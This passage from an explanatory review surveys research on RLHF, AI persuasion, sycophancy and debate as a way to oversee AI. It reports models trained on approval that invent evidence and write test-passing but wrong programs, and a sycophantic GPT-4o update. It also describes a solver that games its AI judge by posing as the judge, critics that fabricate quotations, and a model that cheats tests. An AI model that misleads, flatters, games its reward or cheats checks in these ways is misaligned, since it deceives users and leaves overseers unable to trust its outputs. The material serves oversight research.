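All three teams allowed the AI to invent evidence in the experiments in the table, so this doesn't explain why their results differ. It does explain why their results look worse than those of the best-known earlier work, in which AI systems used mostly accurate evidence to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. That work showed that people respond to good evidence, but it couldn't show whether they would respond just as much to bad evidence, because the AI never deliberately offered any.

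Payment may matter too. Liu and colleagues paid people for right answers, but Jones and colleagues didn't. Sperber and Mercier would expect people to check claims more carefully when they have something to lose by being wrong. No experiment here varied only the payment, so its effect is unknown.

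## What happens when AI is trained on human approval

The AI systems in these experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned and were not rewarded for winning. In RLHF, the reward depends on human approval, so training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

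Wen and colleagues trained small models on signals meant to imitate human judgement. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how their judges had worked in a pilot study, where they mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

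New judges then assessed answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Judges earned more when they were right.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
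|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Overall approval in that row rose much less than acceptance of wrong answers, which suggests that judges also became more doubtful of correct ones.

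The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on their tests, and training had made the model good at writing programs that pass the kind of test a person writes. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set. On the passages, the trained model invented more believable evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

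When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers were much less misleading than under the imitation signals. The problem therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model that hadn't read the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that the reward models never saw the passages and so could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred words of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that about 87% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the questions. When the researchers ran the original code themselves, the trained model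 chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

A model in this position can't learn to be right, and it isn't penalized for wrong answers. Yudkowsky splits a rating into true value and error, and here the search had hardly any true value to find.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they hid the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original drop in accuracy therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

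Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, because real judges often lack the time to check a long source. This is reasonable to study, but a judge who has read none of the passage is an extreme case, and developers would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because about two thirds of the problem descriptions reached the model in full. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not use human judges.

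The experiment still shows that training on a signal with no information about whether answers are correct made wrong answers more convincing, even to new judges who had the passage in front of them. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the signal usually carries some of that information.

Training can make a model more accurate but also make its wrong answers more misleading. Suppose half of a model's answers are right before training, and judges accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose that after training, 72% of the answers are right, and judges accept 80% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer now has a 76% chance of being right, but the judges' approval raises that chance by only four percentage points, down from ten. Nobody has checked whether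 this happened in the corrected experiment.

### Selecting replies because they persuade

Developers who use RLHF reward approval as a proxy for good answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead selected for persuasion itself. They ran three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. An AI system then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

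The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two open models, this moved people 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because the reward model had less varied replies to choose from. Picking the best of 12 replies is also a much weaker search than the ones Gao and colleagues ran.

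A bigger change came from ordinary product development. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain in persuasion to differences in OpenAI's later training, whose details aren't public. Training on human approval may have been responsible, but the comparison can't show that.

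Persuasion depended most on how many checkable claims a model made, true or false, so these results don't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, their average effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. With that instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies for persuasion also increased the number of claims the open models made.

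Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. Persuasion changed by −0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, they found no sign that extra inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because a model runs out of good ones.

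People hear more falsehoods from the most persuasive AI, whether the falsehoods cause the persuasion or only accompany it. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, people heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with an average of about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate across all conditions.

### AI against champion debaters

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, human persuaders may lose to AI mainly because they type too slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic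 did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace, the estimated gap between it and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

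This result somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that human judgement is only as robust as human persuaders forced it to be. At a human pace, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared person, so it doesn't seem to have found a trick that debaters lack. Its advantage came from going faster than any human speaker can. A listener who hears many relevant facts may conclude that the case is strong. That is sensible when the speaker had to learn each fact, but less so when a machine can produce dozens in seconds. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a longer list of arguments may be more likely to include one that suits the listener.

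Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners rated the AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale when it had to keep to a human pace. If developers trained a model on ratings like these, it would learn to make more claims, and the raters would do little to keep them accurate.

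But people's resistance only weakened, whereas Yudkowsky predicts that it would break down. The AI and the coached debaters differed by a few points on a 100-point scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems were also ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show what a strong search for persuasive messages would produce.

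### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

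The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

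The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Users who give a thumbs-up to flattering answers will also prefer a flattering model in a trial. The expert testers did better, perhaps because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles and didn't just ask themselves whether they liked it.

The episode is mixed evidence about RLHF. Training on user approval seems to have made the model worse, but OpenAI says that its main reward signal had previously restrained sycophancy. It doesn't explain what that signal consisted of. It had also changed several things at once, and described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

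### When approval rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and work out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It follows that

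odds of agreeing after = odds before × (average e^(βr) of agreeing answers) / (average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

For example, suppose the model agrees 20% of the time at first, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% with β = 2, and to 65% with β = 4. If the correcting answers score 0.5 more instead, the same training lowers the rate to 8% and 3%. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can turn a decrease in agreement into an increase as β grows, because they come to dominate the average.

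Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions, increasingly so as the number of answers grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

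Ordinary RLHF therefore differs from training for persuasion. On most of these questions, the reward favoured telling the user they were wrong, presumably because the people behind the preference data could often see which answer was accurate and cared about it. But a model can still get worse overall, and one was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering all became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks.

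Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up works this way, whereas a paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question. The GPT-4o episode fits this idea, but they haven't tested it.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

Measurements since then show no steady rise in sycophancy. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Anthropic uses automated audits to score its models' sycophancy from 1 (least) to 10. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for its successor, Opus 5.5.

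A single score can hide how much a model's response depends on the kind of pushback, though. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven recent models moral dilemmas, then replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user pushed back. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the line. When the user only expressed mild doubt about the answer, the difference was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points, so GPT-5 mini gave in more easily in the first test and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the second. The pushback hardly affected Claude Opus 5 in either test. Models were far easier to sway on dilemmas where their answers had varied from one attempt to the next, much as people are easier to persuade when they are unsure.

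A model is sometimes right to change its answer. Huang and Zhang found that, when challenged on arithmetic problems, one model reworked the sum and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without showing any working. A developer who penalised every change of answer would also discourage the corrections.

It is also unclear how much harm ordinary flattery does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the AI. On tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved slightly.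 Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the AI's information and discounted its flattery because they were used to it. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the two groups moved less towards each other, but still didn't end up further apart than people who had no AI.

Users also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They suggest that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, approval would not reward flattery beyond that level, which may not be the level that gives the best advice. Their participants gave these ratings after making a decision, whereas a ChatGPT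 user can give a thumbs-up as soon as an answer appears, before finding out whether it was any good.

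## What experiments with opposing arguers found

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer and nobody argues against it. They have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, but it may be an unfairly weak one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that an AI free to choose its own answer doesn't have to defend one it would reject.

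### Debates about a hidden story

The first tests used QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer them. When Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge but not from the debaters, debate beat consultancy with human debaters but not with AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy with AI debaters too. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, where judges could see everything the debaters saw, and found smaller and less consistent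 gains.

Hiding the story from judges is a convenient way to make them weaker than the debaters, but it means that they mainly need facts. Two opponents will supply more of the relevant facts than a single consultant, because each looks for passages that the other would rather leave out. Judges who can read the whole story benefit only if the debate helps them reason about it. Elasky and colleagues think the weaker results when judges could read the text suggest that some of the early success came from finding evidence.

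The judges in these experiments could also trust the evidence. Khan and colleagues gave debaters a tool that marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story, and told judges to rely only on marked quotations. Without the tool, they say, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. In the chats about conspiracy theories, by contrast, an AI could cite documents that didn't exist.

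With that protection, debate was very informative. If the two answers are equally likely at the start, the one chosen by a judge who is right 88% of the time is about 7 times as likely to be correct as the other, compared with 3.5 times for a judge who is right 78% of the time. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters.

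### Correcting people, or returning them to chance

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people without hidden text or verified quotations. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

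Each participant chose which of two statements seemed true, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only paid for exploratory research. One debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, participants had to decide for themselves which debater was inventing facts.

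| What people did between their two answers | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. But those 92 people had started below chance. If they had all guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that alone would have produced just over half of the gain.

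The people who read both sides don't seem to have been guessing when they changed their minds, though. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. People who questioned a consultant gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones (18 of 41, against 16 of 39). Reading both sides therefore seems to have made people more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

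It is less clear that this group ended up more accurate than chance. It answered 53 of 92 questions correctly (58%), and someone guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the group's accuracy is about 47% to 67%. The difference between its final accuracy and the consultancy group's could also be due to chance.

The two groups that went on to a discussion provide more evidence, because they had read the same kind of debate and had also started close to 50%. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. The margin of error runs from 53% to 64%, so debate left people more accurate than chance. But the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, far below the 7 that Khan and colleagues' judges reached with verified quotations.

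Most of the improvement among the 92 came from people with a mistaken general belief, who went from 20% right to 44%, still less than half. The choice of topics may also have raised scores, because in all ten the true position credits scientists with more than the false one does. Anyone who left a debate more impressed by modern technology would have scored better, whether or not they had judged the arguments well.

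Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while that of the 92 judges who read a debate rose from 58 to 68. A developer who chose between the two methods based on judges' confidence would have chosen consultancy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate, when judges who rated theirs at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time.

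The highest accuracy came from voting. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and combined their answers by vote. When confident people's votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The final figure is close to what we would expect from majority voting, since three judges who are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes will have a correct majority 63% of the time. Weighting by confidence got only two more groups right than a simple majority vote. The votes reused answers that people had already given, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works.

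Accuracy barely changed when participants discussed the question with each other, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion had helped the students with the Linda puzzle much more, but those students could work out the answer from facts that everyone accepted. These participants had mostly learned their facts from two AIs that contradicted each other.

Rhetorical style sways people even when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that it shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right.

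### AI judges and the pull of the majority

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge debates too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, most of which could already answer most of the questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that change narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

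Carro and colleagues also told some models to adopt a false belief, to imitate people who are mistaken. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may stick to a belief only because it is following instructions.

They then formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which read a debate and discussed it. Two of the three judges were told to hold the true belief in half of the panels, and the false one in the other half. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%.

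A lone judge in the minority was no more likely to hold out when right than when wrong. Minority judges who had been told the truth gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those who had been told the falsehood switched to the right answer 18% of the time. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that the truth had an advantage. The panels behaved much like the villagers in the model of conformist transmission, whose majority grew whether it was right or wrong. In Claidière and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people ignored the majority when they solved logic puzzles.

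Making the judges agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Conformity couldn't have raised accuracy much here, since the researchers had given half of the panels a mistaken majority. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Mixed panels did better. When Carro and colleagues used several models and gave them different personas, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. In these panels, minority judges who had been told the truth gave up the right answer 11% of the time, while those who had been told the falsehood adopted the right answer 28% of the time. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

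### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which an opponent helps an AI judge that already has access to the whole problem. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, then acted as the critic and wrote a critique agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and explaining why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. No model had to defend an assigned answer, in either debate or consultancy.

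Each judge's score measured how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would earn a low score. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weak one, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. In the other two, it had no detectable effect.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For example, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model. The model had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one, where it mostly summarised the critic's opinion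 instead.

Where a critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Reducing wrong acceptances is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake. The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the successful ones also involved the most capable models. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and concluded that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate. This may partly explain why the smallest models in Carro and colleagues' experiments got worse.

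### Making debaters more persuasive

These experiments mostly used models as they were, but in training a model would be rewarded for winning. Khan and colleagues imitated this to a limited extent by having debaters write up to 16 versions of each argument and use the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. As debaters became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When consultants became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate.

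This is good evidence for Ngo's hope that an opponent can turn the pressure to persuade into pressure to be right. But it is limited, because choosing among 16 arguments is a much weaker search than the one Yudkowsky worries about, and because the debaters' quotations could all be checked.

If rewarding persuasion can make judges more accurate, it might even work as well as rewarding accuracy directly. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the two on the hidden stories. They started with 35 short instructions for debaters, such as to use data, then repeatedly discarded the worse half and had a model write variations on the rest, without retraining any models. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that helped debaters win, and the other kept those that helped an AI judge reach the right answer.

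The instructions selected for persuasion often did as well on new questions as those selected for truth, or better. Their accuracy also dropped less from the selection questions to new ones, with a difference of up to 14 percentage points. This advantage was clearest when the researchers used only three to ten questions for selection, few enough that an instruction can look truthful by luck. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, selecting for truth did slightly better.

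Selecting for persuasion also rewarded dishonesty. In one run with the smallest model, instructions that encouraged deception overtook those based on logic in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't select for persuasion alone.

Some of the honest side's success may come from the debater's own views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which preceded their study of human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked four models 145 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They kept only the questions each model answered consistently, then had the models argue both sides before an AI judge. All four won more often when they defended the view they had given beforehand. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debaters' own views as clearer and more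 relevant.

A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. It picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. But if models do argue better for what they believe, the honest side would have had an advantage in experiments where the debaters knew the right answer. Jones and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their AI persuader. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater that sincerely believed a falsehood might defend it as well as its opponent defended the truth.

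### Training a solver against a critic

Early attempts to train models to debate were disappointing. Radhakrishnan (2023) found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges answered questions about the QuALITY stories more accurately after the model had practised by debating copies of itself.

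In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate could also improve the answers a model gives. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is like RLHF except that an AI model does the judging. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. As the solver, the model wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training, read both and gave eight verdicts. If six of them favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained one version with the same judge but no critic, and another with an answer key.

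At its best, the model solved 72.6% of new problems after training with an AI judge alone, 74.7% after training with a judge and a critic, and 77.3% after training with the answer key. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The difference grew as training went on. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. It had learned to add passages in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

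These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

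Even with a limit, the critic didn't become honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but it was rewarded only for defeating the solver, and eventually it rarely conceded. It found real gaps in the reasoning and also quibbled about the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations from the solution and often fooled the judge. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy to nearly what it had been with the stronger judge.

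Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with a similar method. Kenton and colleagues say that the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Their model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they limited its reasoning, apparently to leave it room to improve. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Guan and Hou trained small models under the prover-estimator rules. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

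All of this training used AI judges, and Kenton and colleagues used only mathematics problems with known answers. They expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that even in mathematics, it was easier to train the critic to recognise the truth than to convince the judge of it. They used the answer key to train the critic on a fixed set of solutions. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from.

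## How human judgement can be used as a training signal

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, adding a critic made an AI judge more reliable, but training with an answer key still produced the most accurate model. Developers who have a good check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement should usually use it.

### Checks that nobody has to find convincing

In mathematics, such checks can cover every step of a very long proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check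 each step of a proof. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. This claimed proof was checked as code, so nobody had to find the argument convincing. Someone still had to judge whether the statement in the code means the same as the hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long, plus the definitions it relies on. The check also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, so a model trained only to pass it would not be rewarded for writing proofs that people can learn from.

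Tests of computer programs are weaker, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible programming tasks. If a model passes the tests by cheating during training, it gets rewarded for cheating.

Developers can also wait for outcomes and use them to score a model. For example, they could reward it for correctly predicting the results of experiments. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), point out that science has corrected many errors of judgement by testing ideas against results. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Correction works less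 well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. It can also come too late. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

Another possibility is to train a model on questions with answer keys and hope that its good judgement carries over to other questions. It may well do so, but Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can measure this directly without a way to evaluate the model's answers to the other questions. Judges are therefore still needed to evaluate those answers.

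### Finding out how good the judges are

Developers can test judges by mixing in questions with known answers, without telling the judges which ones they are. An AI should argue for the true answer on half of these questions and for a false one on the other half. The shares of true and false answers that the judges accept then give the truth advantage and the likelihood ratio.

Small truth advantages are expensive to measure. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, an AI persuaded people 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

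n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items on each side. For 76% and 82%, this is about 720 true answers and 720 false ones. With about 60 of each, as in that experiment, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size was only about 13%. Large gaps are much cheaper to find. For the gap between 65% and 33% that human persuaders showed in the same research, about 35 items on each side would be enough.

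The formula assumes that the items are independent, so a group of judges who all see the same few questions would need more items. Testing each judge separately is rarely practical, because 1,440 items at five minutes each would take one person 120 hours.

The AI should argue both sides, because otherwise a judge can score well just by believing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who could check GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

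Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to an AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. On factual questions, those who went beyond a single exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI on the rest. This would raise their scores even if they had no skill at spotting bad arguments, and the benefit would shrink as models came to know more than the people judging them.

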